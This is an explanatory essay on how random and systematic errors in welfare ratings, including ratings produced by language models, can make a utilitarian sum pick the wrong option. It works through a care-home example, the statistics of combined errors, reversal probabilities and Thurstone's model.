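# How noise in welfare ratings reverses utilitarian choices

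## What does a utilitarian procedure do with welfare ratings, and what is a reversal?

Act utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right action is the one, among those available, that does the most total good for the people it affects, with each person counting equally. To apply the theory, someone has to estimate how each action would affect each person's welfare (how well that person's life goes), add up the estimates for each action and compare the sums. Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1781, treated this as "moral arithmetic", and Anderson and Anderson (2011) point out in *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics* that the arithmetic needs a scale for such things as how intense a pleasure is and how long it lasts.

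An early program called JEREMY, which Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, carried out a version of this sum. The full formula behind it takes three numbers for each person:

total net pleasure of an action = the sum, over everyone affected, of intensity × duration × probability

A pleasure of intensity 2 that lasts three days and has an even chance of happening adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the total. Displeasure has a negative intensity, so it lowers the total. The action with the highest total is the right one, and if two actions tie, both are right.

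JEREMY left out duration. For each person and each action, the user chose one of five levels of pleasure, from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", and one of three levels of likelihood. The program converted the levels of pleasure to 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2 and the levels of likelihood to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplied the two and summed over people. The user made all the judgements, and the scale was coarse. Someone very likely to find an action very pleasurable contributed 1.6. If the user hesitated and chose "somewhat pleasurable", the same person contributed 0.8, and that difference could easily decide between two actions with similar totals.

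Anderson and colleagues argued that a machine could follow utilitarianism at least as well as a human being, because it can calculate strictly and impartially and consider every option. They added that the machine would need the same data as a person. Adding up those data is the easier part. *Bounded Morality* (2026), which formally treats moral theories as ways of allocating limited computation, likewise describes a utilitarian strategy that focuses on representing as many affected parties as possible and keeps the aggregation simple.

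Whether a procedure should aim for the highest total welfare is a separate dispute. Anderson and colleagues moved on to a theory with several duties, partly because a pure utilitarian sum can permit killing one person to save five. But noisy ratings are a problem even for someone who accepts the utilitarian aim, because they can lead the procedure to choose an option whose true total is not the highest.

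### From entered numbers to prompted ones

The next step was to train a model to supply the numbers. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset called ETHICS, part of which concerns utilitarianism. Paid online workers wrote pairs of short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person involved. In one pair, a mother insists either on getting texts during her child's first date or on coming along. Other workers ranked the pairs again, and the team discarded those on which people substantially disagreed, leaving about 23,000. The researchers then trained language models to output a single number for each scenario. They tested only whether the more pleasant scenario in a pair got the higher number, because utilities have no natural zero or unit. Doubling all the utilities, or adding ten to each, changes nothing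 that they represent.

Much of this ordering was present in language models before anyone trained them for it. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) used an OpenAI model to convert each ETHICS scenario into a long list of numbers, then found the single direction along which these lists varied most. They used the human rankings only to identify the pleasant end of that direction and set a threshold. This method ordered 73.9% of test pairs correctly, compared with 74.6% for a model trained on all the rankings. Part of this accuracy comes from the scenarios, as the researchers acknowledge, because the people who wrote them had pleasantness in mind.

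Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023), in *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*, simply asked GPT-4 which of two situations a normal American would prefer. Its answers agreed with the human ranking on 88% of a sample of 100 hard pairs. Three earlier systems with specialised training had scored between 67% and 76%. But GPT-4 only had to pick one of the two situations, and a utilitarian sum needs quantities.

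*SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) came closer to that sum, using language models to do what JEREMY's user had done by hand. Given a request that someone might send to a chatbot, the model lists everyone whom a helpful answer could affect, the actions that might harm or benefit them, and the effects of each action. It then labels each effect for likelihood, extent and immediacy. A separate formula turns the labels into weights, multiplies them and adds up the products to give a harmfulness score for screening requests. The model lists more than ten affected parties per request on average, with three to ten actions for each party and three to seven effects for each action, which makes about ninety rated effects at the low end. The score has the structure of Bentham's sum, but the weights that the team fitted to labelled examples are far from utilitarian, since a benefit counts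 for 7.59% as much as a harm.

Current models will also produce welfare figures for individual people. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the profiles of 93,901 survey respondents in 66 countries and territories and asked for each respondent's life satisfaction. The respondents' average satisfaction rose by 0.217 points with each step up a ten-step income ladder. All six models predicted a rise, but it was too steep, at between 0.239 and 0.284 points per step. Their ratings also varied too little within each income group, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of between 0.864 and 1.642, compared with 2.168 for the respondents. Some narrowing is expected because a profile leaves out much of what makes a person satisfied, and a sensible forecast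 stays near the average when facts are missing. Missing facts do not explain the steeper slope, and averaging the six models' ratings would not cancel that error, because all six err in the same direction.

Ratings can also go wrong because they measure the wrong thing. *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024), a critique by academic philosophers, objects that only hedonists, who think nothing but pleasure and pain counts, equate welfare with pleasantness. It also objects that the utilitarian pairs are poorly labelled. A model could match every ranking in the dataset and still misjudge what is good for people. It therefore helps to distinguish two quantities. An action's *true welfare* is the total effect it would have on everyone's welfare. Its *estimated welfare* is the total that the procedure computes from the ratings, whether those come from a person, a trained model or a prompted one.

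### The care-home example

Suppose a care home with four residents has money for one of two changes. Action A opens a new sitting room. Three residents would gain 6, 4 and 3 points of welfare, and the fourth, whose bedroom is next door, would lose 1. Action B pays for a weekly outing. The first three would gain 5, 2 and 2 points, and the fourth would stay at home, with no change in welfare. Each number is the total effect on one resident, combining intensity and duration. The effects are certain, so the numbers don't need to be weighted by probability.

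The true welfare of A is 6 + 4 + 3 − 1 = 12, and the true welfare of B is 5 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 9. A is therefore the right choice, even though it makes one resident worse off and B harms nobody. The *margin*, written Δ, is the difference in true welfare between the best option and a rival, which is 3 here.

A rater can rank every effect correctly and still cause the procedure to miss A. Suppose a rater puts the fourth resident's loss under A at −8 instead of −1 and rates the other seven effects correctly. Its ranking of all eight effects is still right, since that loss is the lowest number either way, and it would get full marks on the kind of test Hendrycks and colleagues used. But its totals are 5 for A and 9 for B, so the procedure picks the outing.

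That is one large mistake. Small random ones can have the same result. Let each of the eight ratings miss the true value by a random amount, unrelated to the misses in the other seven. The standard deviation of this error is the *rating noise*, written σ. With σ = 1 and errors that follow the usual bell curve, about two ratings in three land within a point of the truth, which sounds respectable on a scale where the effects run from −1 to +6. Here are the true effects and two invented runs of such a rater:

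| | A, true | B, true | A, first run | B, first run | A, second run | B, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First resident | +6 | +5 | +4.8 | +5.9 | +6.5 | +4.7 |
| Second resident | +4 | +2 | +3.6 | +2.6 | +3.2 | +3.1 |
| Third resident | +3 | +2 | +3.3 | +1.5 | +3.2 | +1.4 |
| Fourth resident | −1 | 0 | −1.7 | +0.8 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 10.0 | 10.8 | 12.6 | 9.4 |

In the first run, B wins by 0.8 points, although A's true total is 3 points higher. No rating is off by more than 1.2 points, and two of the errors favour A. But the errors sum to −2.0 for A and +1.8 for B, which moves the comparison 3.8 points towards B. This is a *reversal*, meaning that the procedure picks an option other than the one with the highest true welfare.

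Nobody could detect the reversal from the first run alone. The procedure has only the *observed margin*, the difference in estimated welfare, and B's observed lead of 0.8 would look the same if B really were slightly better.

### Reversal and re-run disagreement

The second run, on the same case with the same rater, puts A ahead by 3.2. *Re-run disagreement* occurs when two runs of one procedure on the same case pick different options. It is much easier to measure than reversal, because you only have to run the procedure again, whereas counting reversals requires knowing which option is truly best.

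If there is a single best option and two runs disagree, at least one of them is a reversal, since they cannot both have picked it. Two runs that agree can both be reversals. For example, a rater with no random error that always puts the fourth resident's loss at −5 gives A a total of 8 and B a total of 9 on every run. Its re-run disagreement is zero, but it wrongly picks B each time. The bias causes a reversal because it affects only one option. A rater that added a point to all eight ratings would also be biased, but would still put A ahead by 3.

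Biases that favour one option occur in practice. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had language models judge which of two pieces of code was better, and planted cues in the instructions that favoured one of them. Several kinds of cue made the models more likely to choose the favoured piece, which raised accuracy when that piece was correct and lowered it substantially when it was not. Running the judge again does not remove this bias if the cue stays in the instructions.

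The opposite case is a rater whose errors average out to zero. Over many runs, its totals for the care home would average 12 and 9, which are the correct values, but some individual runs would still come out like the first one in the table.

The rate at which repeated runs disagree can be very different from the rate of reversals. Suppose that there are two options, that runs are independent, and that each run has probability p of ending in a reversal. Two runs disagree when exactly one of them is a reversal, which has probability 2p(1 − p). This is 0.18 for both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, so a rater that is right nine times in ten disagrees with itself as often as one that is wrong nine times in ten, and an observer cannot distinguish them by repeating the runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) gave two language models the same comparisons of written answers fifty times, and an average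 of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict. That figure measures instability, and converting it into a rate of reversals would require knowing which answers were in fact better.

How much a point of rating noise matters depends on the gap between the options. In the first run, the sitting room's margin over the outing was only 3 points, and the errors led the procedure to fund the wrong project. If the sitting room had been worth 40 points in total instead of 12, the same errors would have left it far ahead. This suggests that a rater can be accurate enough for a gap of a given size, but not for utilitarian choices in general. If so, evaluating any procedure of this kind requires asking how much noise a particular choice can tolerate before reversals become common.

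## How do errors in single ratings add up in a welfare total?

In the first invented run of the care-home example, the eight errors moved the comparison 3.8 points towards the outing. Errors of the same sizes would have moved it 5.4 points if all eight had favoured the outing. If the errors had cancelled out, the comparison would not have moved. To judge whether a margin is safe, we need to know the typical size of this combined error. We measure it with the *noise of the difference*, written s, which is the standard deviation of the error in the estimated difference between two options' totals.

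### Independent errors

The calculation uses the variance, which is the average squared error, or the standard deviation squared. Take two ratings with errors e₁ and e₂. The square of their sum is

(e₁ + e₂)² = e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂

Suppose that each error averages zero and that the two are independent, meaning that knowing one gives you no information about the other. Then the product e₁e₂ also averages zero, and the last term drops out of the average. This leaves the sum of the two errors' variances, so independent errors combine by adding their variances rather than their standard deviations.

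In the care home, with rating noise σ = 1, the steps are:

- Each rating has an error variance of 1.
- Each total is a sum of four ratings, so its error has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.
- The difference between the totals has a variance of 4 + 4 = 8. B's variance adds even though the procedure subtracts B's total, because an error of −2 has the same square as an error of +2.
- The noise of the difference is therefore s = √8 ≈ 2.83.

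The margin is 3, so Δ/s ≈ 1.06. In other words, the typical error in the comparison is nearly as large as the advantage that the comparison is supposed to detect. The 3.8-point error in the first run was only about 1.3 times s, which is nothing unusual. (Turning Δ/s into a probability of reversal takes a further assumption about the shape of the errors.)

With n_A ratings for one option and n_B for the other, all equally noisy, s = σ√(n_A + n_B). Every rating adds noise, including those that carry no information about which option is better. If the procedure also rated twelve neighbours under each option, and neither change affected them, the margin would still be 3. But the number of ratings would rise from 8 to 32, so s would double to 5.66 and Δ/s would fall to 0.53.

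### Errors that several ratings share

Independence between rating errors is a strong assumption. A rater that overestimates how much older people use sitting rooms will probably overrate the benefit to all the residents who would use this one. This is a *shared error*, an error that pushes several ratings in the same direction.

Suppose A's four ratings also share an error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and B's four ratings share another error of the same standard deviation, unrelated to A's. Each total includes its shared error four times, which adds an error with a standard deviation of 4 × 0.5 = 2 and a variance of 4. The independent errors already gave each total a variance of 4, so the variance is now 8 for each total and 16 for the difference between them. So s = 4, and Δ/s falls from 1.06 to 0.75.

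Someone who checked the ratings one at a time would hardly notice the change. The standard deviation of a single rating's error rises from 1 to √1.25 ≈ 1.12, or 12%, while the noise of the difference rises by 41%. If r is the correlation between any two errors within an option, and σ now stands for the whole error in one rating, the variance of a total of n ratings is

nσ²[1 + (n − 1)r]

The correlation in this example is only 0.2, but with four ratings it already multiplies the variance by 1.6.

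Language models produce correlated errors when they give several ratings at once. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on five competencies each. A model's five scores for an essay tended to be too high or too low together, beyond what the essay's quality explained. Researchers in educational testing call this the halo effect. Among the six cheapest models, the median correlation between these errors was 0.31 when one call produced all five scores and 0.16 when each score came from a separate call.

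If the errors within each care-home option were correlated to that degree, with σ = 1, the first figure would give s ≈ 3.93 and Δ/s ≈ 0.76, and the second s ≈ 3.44 and Δ/s ≈ 0.87. These values are only illustrative, because the correlations come from scores for five aspects of one essay rather than ratings of four people's welfare. Human raters have this problem too. Sunkavalli compared trained people's and models' scores for the same traits of English essays and found no credible evidence that the models had the stronger halo effect.

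### Errors that cancel

A shared error that changes both totals equally does not change the difference between them, so the rater that added a point to all eight ratings still put A ahead by 3.

Errors about a particular person can also cancel. Suppose the rater overestimates how much the first resident enjoys everything. Her gains from the sitting room and from the outing will both be overrated, and the two errors will offset each other when the options are compared. If the errors for the same resident under A and B have a correlation of 0.5, each resident contributes 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the variance of the difference, instead of the 2 contributed when errors are fully independent. Then s = 2, and Δ/s rises to 1.5. Correlation between the options therefore makes the choice safer, unlike correlation between ratings within an option, which makes it less safe.

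Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory that divides the variance in ratings among its sources, makes a similar distinction. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on applying the theory to language models, separates relative error, which changes the order of the things rated, from absolute error, which also includes whatever shifts all the scores up or down. Only relative error matters when both sides of a comparison have the same number of ratings from the same rater.

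The essay scores show how much can cancel. Sunkavalli split their variance into parts, and the square roots of these give typical sizes on the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000:

- about 64 points from a model's general harshness or leniency
- about 59 points from its reaction to a particular essay
- about 43 points from differences between repeated runs

If one model scores two essays on the same topic once each, its general harshness cancels out of the difference between the scores, which has noise of about 103 points. If a different model scores each essay, the noise is about 139 points. Using one model for both essays therefore removes about a quarter of the noise.

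*Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) shows that a utilitarian ranking of options with a fixed population stays the same if every person's welfare u becomes a + ku. The constant a may differ from person to person, but the scale factor k must be positive and the same for everyone. The paper uses this result to study how much a utilitarian needs to know about welfare, but it also applies to a rater's mistakes. The ranking doesn't change if the rater misjudges how well off each resident is to begin with, as long as it makes the same mistake under both options. Nor does it change if the rater doubles everyone's gains and losses.

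It may not stretch only one person's scale. Multiplying only the fourth resident's welfare by five turns the loss of 1 into a loss of 5, which makes B win.

Shrinking every effect by the same factor makes random noise more likely to reverse the ranking. If the rater halves every effect, the totals are 6 and 4.5, so A still leads, but only by 1.5 points. If the random errors stay the same size, Δ/s falls to 0.53.

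Uneven compression alone can reverse the order of A and B. A rater that records every gain above 2 as 2 gives A a total of 5 (2 + 2 + 2 − 1) and B a total of 6 (2 + 2 + 2 + 0). In Sunkavalli's data, the models on average scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. Part of that pattern is an artefact, since some essays had low human scores only because the human marker was too harsh. A check on four sets of English essays, each with two independent human markers, avoided this problem. Compression appeared clearly in two sets and was absent from a third, while the fourth showed the opposite pattern. A user therefore can't tell without checking whether a model's scale is compressed.

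### Offsets when the options affect different numbers of people

Let b be a constant *offset*, an amount that the rater adds to every rating. A total of n ratings is then off by n × b, and the difference between two totals is off by

(n_A − n_B) × b

This is zero when both options have the same number of ratings. Otherwise part of the offset remains.

Suppose the care home compares the sitting room with a third plan, action C, which is a garden path that would affect the four residents and six neighbours. C has a true total of 9, so A's margin is again 3. A rater with an offset of +0.5 adds 2 points across A's four ratings and 5 points across C's ten, which brings both totals to 14. With any larger offset, C wins. An offset of −0.5 makes the totals 10 and 4, so A's lead looks twice as large as it is. A lenient rater therefore favours plans that affect more people, and a harsh rater does the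 reverse. Repeating the ratings would not help, because the offset would be the same each time.

Half a point is 5% of a ten-point scale, and offsets larger than that are common. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, Sunkavalli's most lenient model scored the Brazilian essays an average of 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest scored them 189 points below, a span of 219 points. On the English essays, the models' average scores spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, whereas the two trained people marking each set differed by about 1%. Correlation with human scores, the usual check, would have missed these offsets because it does not change when a constant is added to every score. For the Brazilian essays, all twelve models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56.

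Even the direction of an offset is hard to guess. Eleven of those twelve models were harsher than the human markers, but *Rating the Raters* (2026), which placed language models on a scale calibrated to human judgements of hate speech, found that all of them were less severe than the median human rater, and that models from one provider could differ widely. Offsets also change when a provider updates a model. The average score in Sunkavalli's test fell by 133 points between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. If a procedure rated one option before such an update and the other after it, the shift would enter only one total and would not cancel, even if both options had the same number of ratings.

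The problem is worse for models like those of Hendrycks and colleagues, because training on ranked pairs does not set a zero point. If we used such a model's outputs to rate the effect on each person, adding ten to every rating would add 60 more points to C's total than to A's.

When everyone concerned exists under both options, one fix is to rate all of them under both. This adds ratings for the six neighbours under A, where their true effect is zero, so both totals contain ten ratings and the offset cancels. The six extra ratings also add noise, raising s from √14 ≈ 3.74 to √20 ≈ 4.47 when σ = 1. That increase is worth accepting to remove a 3-point bias, but not to remove a bias of a tenth of a point. The fix also requires the rater to make the same mistake about unaffected people. If the rater correctly writes 0 for each neighbour under A and adds 0.5 to every other rating, C keeps its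 advantage.

If the options change how many people will exist, the procedure cannot fill the gap in this way, because under one option there is nobody to rate. A constant error then has the same effect as a different moral theory. Blackorby and colleagues discuss critical-level utilitarianism, which subtracts a fixed amount α from each person's lifetime welfare before adding up the results. Creating a person then counts as an improvement only if that person's welfare would be above α. A classical utilitarian sets α at zero, the level of a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. If a rater scores every life 0.5 too high, a classical utilitarian who uses those ratings will make the same choices as someone who sets α at −0.5, and who therefore counts creating some slightly bad lives as an improvement. To give the numbers a common meaning, Blackorby and colleagues propose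 setting a neutral life at 0 and an excellent life at 1. This determines what a rating should be, but a rater can still misplace a life between the two points.

### Does a larger number of people make the choice safer?

It does if the procedure rates people separately and the errors are independent. Suppose each option affects N people, and A is better than B by an average of d points per person. The margin is Nd, which grows in proportion to N. The noise of the difference is σ√(2N), which grows only with the square root. Therefore

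Δ/s = (d/σ) × √(N/2)

In the care home, d = 3/4 and N = 4, so Δ/s = 1.06, as before. With 16 residents of the same kind, the margin would be four times as large but the typical error in the comparison only twice as large, so Δ/s would double to 2.12.

Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, proves a more general version. In his model, a planner observes each person's utility with a random error and is also unsure how to compare one person's utility scale with another's. If these errors are independent from person to person and correct on average, the option with the highest observed welfare will almost certainly be close to the best one in a large enough population. The population that guarantees this is

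8(M²σ_c² + σ_ε²) / (pδ²)

Here M limits how large the utilities are, σ_c² is the variance of the scale errors, σ_ε² is the variance of the errors in observed utility, δ is the acceptable loss in average welfare, and p is the acceptable chance of a larger loss. In Pivato's example, M = 5, σ_c² = 1, σ_ε² = 5, δ = 0.2 and p = 0.01, and the formula gives 600,000 people. Because δ is a loss per person, a choice that is close to the best on average can still fall short by 120,000 points of total welfare (0.2 points for each of 600,000 people).

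The theorem holds even if a person's errors are correlated across the options, but it requires that errors be uncorrelated across people. The benefit of adding more people depends on this second condition. Suppose again that each option's ratings share an error with a standard deviation of c. The noise in the difference becomes √(2Nσ² + 2N²c²). For large N the second term dominates, so the margin and the noise both grow in proportion to N, and Δ/s approaches a ceiling of d/(c√2).

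The extreme case is a procedure that rates one typical person under each option and multiplies the result by N. It also multiplies the error by N, so Δ/s is the same for any number of people. The table shows Δ/s in all three cases, with d = 0.75 and σ = 1:

| People affected by each option | Separate ratings, independent errors | Separate ratings, plus a shared error of 0.5 | One rating per option, multiplied by N |
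|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.06 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 2.12 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 5.30 | 1.04 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 53.0 | 1.06 | 0.53 |

If the ratings share an error of half a point, rating ten thousand people makes the choice no more reliable than rating four people whose errors are independent.

It therefore matters whether a model's errors about different people are independent, and two experiments give reason to doubt that they are. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked a model the same question several times and measured how strongly its errors were correlated. For models in the Qwen3 family the correlation was between 0.944 and 0.972, so nearly all the error came from something stable in the model rather than chance variation between runs. Different models also make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors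 of nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, and together they carried about as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

Both experiments measured repeated judgements of the same item. A total depends on one rater's errors about different people, which may be less correlated. Still, a stable misconception about what outings are like for older people would probably affect the rating of every resident who goes on one.

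*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) is a closer match to welfare totals because it studies averages over many different items. Three models judged the safety of 141 chatbot answers. Variation between repeated runs was a large source of error for single answers, but contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the overall average. The choice of judge contributed 43.8%, and adding more answers would not have reduced that part. In another of Messing's datasets, confidence intervals that left out sources of error shared across items became less trustworthy as the number of items grew. Shared errors are somewhat less of a problem when comparing welfare totals, because a judge's general leniency cancels between two options with equal numbers of ratings, though a judge's mistaken view of one option does not cancel.

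### One rating for a whole group

Multiplying a single rating is tempting when an action affects thousands of people, and it can make the comparison almost worthless. Suppose one policy gives 1,000 people 0.5 points each, for a total of 500, and another gives 60 people 8 points each, for a total of 480. The first policy is better by 20 points. The procedure rates one typical member of each group, with σ = 1, and multiplies by the size of the group. The errors in the two totals then have standard deviations of 1,000 and 60, so

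s = √(1,000² + 60²) ≈ 1,002

and Δ/s is about 0.02. If the rater gives the typical member of the large group 0.47 instead of 0.5, that group's total is 470, and the procedure picks the wrong policy. On a scale of whole numbers the rater could not even express the right answer. It would have to write 0 or 1, for a total of either nothing or 1,000.

A better rating for the small group would not help, because more than 99% of the variance comes from the large group. Rating all 1,060 people separately, with independent errors, would reduce s to about 33 and raise Δ/s to 0.61. The margin would still be smaller than s, but the ratings would give some information about which policy is better.

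### Errors in products

So far each rating has been a single number. In the full formula behind JEREMY, each person's contribution is intensity × duration × probability. Li and colleagues' scoring formula also multiplies three labels, and in both formulas each factor has its own error.

For products it is easiest to work with errors as percentages. If each factor is off by a small percentage, the product is off by roughly the sum of the three percentages, and the variances of independent percentage errors add as before. With errors of 20% in each factor, the error in the product is about

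√(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.35

or 35%. (The exact figure, which includes the products of the errors, is 35.3%.) For an effect worth 3 points, that is rating noise of about 1 point.

Errors in the factors distort the product more when they go in the same direction. A rater that overestimates all three factors by 20% gets a product 1.2³ ≈ 1.73 times the correct value, and one that underestimates all three by 20% gets 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 times the correct value. If a rater is equally likely to do either, its estimate of each factor is correct on average, but it overstates effects by about 12% on average because the overestimates of the product are larger than the underestimates.

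Percentage errors also make large effects noisier than small ones. One person's gain of 30 points has noise of about 10.6 points. Ten separate gains of 3 points add up to the same total, but if their errors are independent, their combined noise is only about 3.3 points. Small probabilities need particular care, because a tiny slip can be a large percentage error. For example, writing 2% instead of 1% for the chance of a disaster doubles the disaster's weight in the sum.

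An error in a factor that all effects share does not change the ranking on its own. If the sitting room and the outings would both run for the same number of years, overestimating that number by 20% raises the totals from 12 and 9 to 14.4 and 10.8, and A stays ahead.

### Which errors grow, shrink or cancel

For two options that each affect N people, unless the table states otherwise, the main kinds of error behave as follows:

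| Error | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|
| Independent error in each person's rating | Grows with √N, so it shrinks relative to a margin that grows with N |
| Error shared by all the ratings of one option | Grows with N, as fast as the margin |
| Error in one rating that the procedure multiplies by N | Grows with N, as fast as the margin |
| The same error about a person under both options | Cancels |
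| Constant offset, equal numbers of ratings | Cancels |
| Constant offset, unequal numbers of ratings | Leaves (n_A − n_B) × b |
| Wrong scale, the same for everyone | Keeps the order of the true totals, but a compressed scale shrinks the margin relative to random noise |
| Wrong scale for one person or group | Can reverse the order |
| Independent errors in the factors of a product | Combine into a larger percentage error, such as 35% from three errors of 20% |

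## How likely is a reversal for a given margin and amount of noise?

In the care home, the sitting room's true margin over the outing is 3 points, and the noise of the difference is 2.83 points. A reversal happens when the combined rating errors favour the outing by more than 3 points. How often this happens depends on how the errors are distributed as well as their typical size. The usual starting point is to assume that they follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

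Let e be the error in the estimated difference between the two totals, so that

observed margin = Δ + e

The procedure picks the worse option when the observed margin is negative, which means that e is below −Δ. Dividing by s puts this in standard deviations: e/s has to be below −Δ/s. If e is normal and averages zero, then e/s follows the standard normal distribution, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The function Φ gives the probability that a draw from this distribution falls below a given number, or in other words the area under the bell curve to the left of that number. The chance of a reversal is therefore

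p = Φ(−Δ/s)

| Δ/s | Chance of a reversal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.13% |

(At exactly zero neither option is better, so 50% is the value that the chance approaches as the margin shrinks.)

The care home's ratio of 1.06 gives a chance of reversal of about 14%, or one run in seven. The shared error of half a point lowered the ratio to 0.75, which raises the chance to 23%. For the two policies affecting 1,000 and 60 people, where the procedure rated one typical member of each group, the ratio was 0.02 and the chance is 49%, so a coin toss would have worked almost as well.

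Language models make mistakes less often as the gap grows. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 which of two chatbot answers was better and compared its choices with reference scores. GPT-5 agreed with the reference on 66.3% of pairs with small gaps and 94.1% of pairs with large ones. Under the formula, those rates correspond to ratios of about 0.42 and 1.56.

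If the errors do not average zero, the margin must be shifted by the average error before the formula is applied. For example, the rater that put the fourth resident's loss at −5 instead of −1 shifts the comparison 4 points towards the outing. If it also has the usual random noise, its observed margin averages −1, and it reverses the choice with probability Φ(1/2.83), or 64%. Reducing this rater's random noise would make it wrong more often, because random errors would less often offset the bias by enough to make it choose the sitting room.

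### Tolerance

Suppose that the care home accepts a reversal in at most 5% of runs. The standard normal distribution has 5% of its area below −1.645, so Δ/s must be at least 1.645, and s can be at most 3/1.645 ≈ 1.82. Since s = σ√8 here, the rating noise can be at most about 0.65. This is the *tolerance*, the largest rating noise at which the chance of a reversal stays within the limit. For independent and equally noisy ratings it is

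Δ / (z√(n_A + n_B))

where z is 1.28 for a limit of 10%, 1.645 for 5% and 2.33 for 1%. With a limit of 1%, the care home's tolerance is about 0.46. Ratings with σ = 1 are too noisy for any of these limits. But moderate improvements help a lot, because the tail of the bell curve thins out quickly. Reducing σ from 0.65 to 0.46, which is less than a third, removes four-fifths of the reversals.

Tolerance is proportional to the margin. If the sitting room were better by only 1.5 points, the tolerances would halve, to 0.32 and 0.23. A rater with σ = 0.65 just meets the 5% limit when the margin is 3 points, but would reverse 21% of choices at this smaller margin. If the sitting room were worth 40 points in total, its margin would be 31 and the 5% tolerance would be 6.7 points, so even a very poor rater would be accurate enough.

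Sometimes reducing σ can't meet the 5% limit. If the four ratings of each option share an error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the shared errors alone give s = 2.83, so the procedure would reverse 14% of choices even if σ were zero. The care home would first have to reduce the shared error's standard deviation to below about 0.32.

### What repeated runs reveal

An auditor who cannot measure p directly can still run the procedure again. If each run has fresh errors, re-run disagreement is 2p(1 − p), as before, which is about 25% in the care home. If the procedure is right more often than it is wrong, the auditor can work backwards from the disagreement rate d:

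p = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

This calculation fails when errors repeat. Suppose that part of the error is the same on every run of a case, as when a rater has a fixed misconception about outings. Let q be the chance of a reversal in one particular case, given its fixed error. Across many similar cases q varies, and its average is p. The average disagreement is then

2p(1 − p) − 2 × (variance of q)

so repeated error can only lower it. The table keeps the care home's margin and total noise and changes only the share of the error variance that repeats. The percentages are averages over many cases of this kind.

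| Share of error variance that repeats | Reversals | Re-run disagreement | Reversals an auditor would infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 25% | 14% |
| Half | 14% | 18% | 10% |
| 95% | 14% | 6% | 3% |
| All | 14% | 0% | 0% |

The third row may be the most realistic, because Yang and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.944 between Qwen3 models' repeated errors.

Research on human choice has the same difficulty. *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013) describes people who hold a "true" preference during one block of questions, sometimes answer against it by mistake, and may hold a different preference in the next block. With an error rate of r, two answers to the same question within a block conflict with probability 2r(1 − r). In one invented example, a person answers the same question twice in each of 20 blocks, choosing A both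 times in the first eight blocks and B both times in the other twelve. Answers within a block never conflict, although independent answers with the same overall proportions would conflict 48% of the time. "True" here means only what the person steadily prefers, so the error rate doesn't count mistaken but steady preferences.

### Thurstone's model

The reversal formula comes from *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, a 1927 paper by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. People who compare two samples of handwriting do not always give the same answer. Thurstone supposed that each sample produces an impression of excellence that varies from one occasion to the next, and that the observer picks whichever sample seems better at that moment. The law is

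S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the samples' positions on a scale of excellence, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the impressions, and r is the correlation between them. The number x₁₂ is the share of judgements that favour the first sample, converted into standard deviations of the normal curve. The square root corresponds to s. A generous mood that improves both impressions makes r positive and reduces the noise, just as errors about the same resident partly cancel.

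Thurstone used the law to infer distances from choices. If the sitting room wins 85.6% of runs, the normal curve gives 1.06 standard deviations, and multiplying by s = 2.83 recovers the margin of 3. Thurstone also used the law to measure moral opinion about the relative seriousness of offences, as *The Measurement of Value* recounts.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this model to language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They put most questions ten times, and swapped the order of the options to average out any preference for the first or second position. They then fitted a mean μ and a variance σ² to each outcome, so that the predicted chance of choosing x over y was

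Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

The fit improved with model size. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) applied the method to 102,960 answers from GPT-5.1 about teaching scenarios, and the fitted model predicted the preferred scenario in 92.79% of pairs.

### Does the fitted variance measure rating error?

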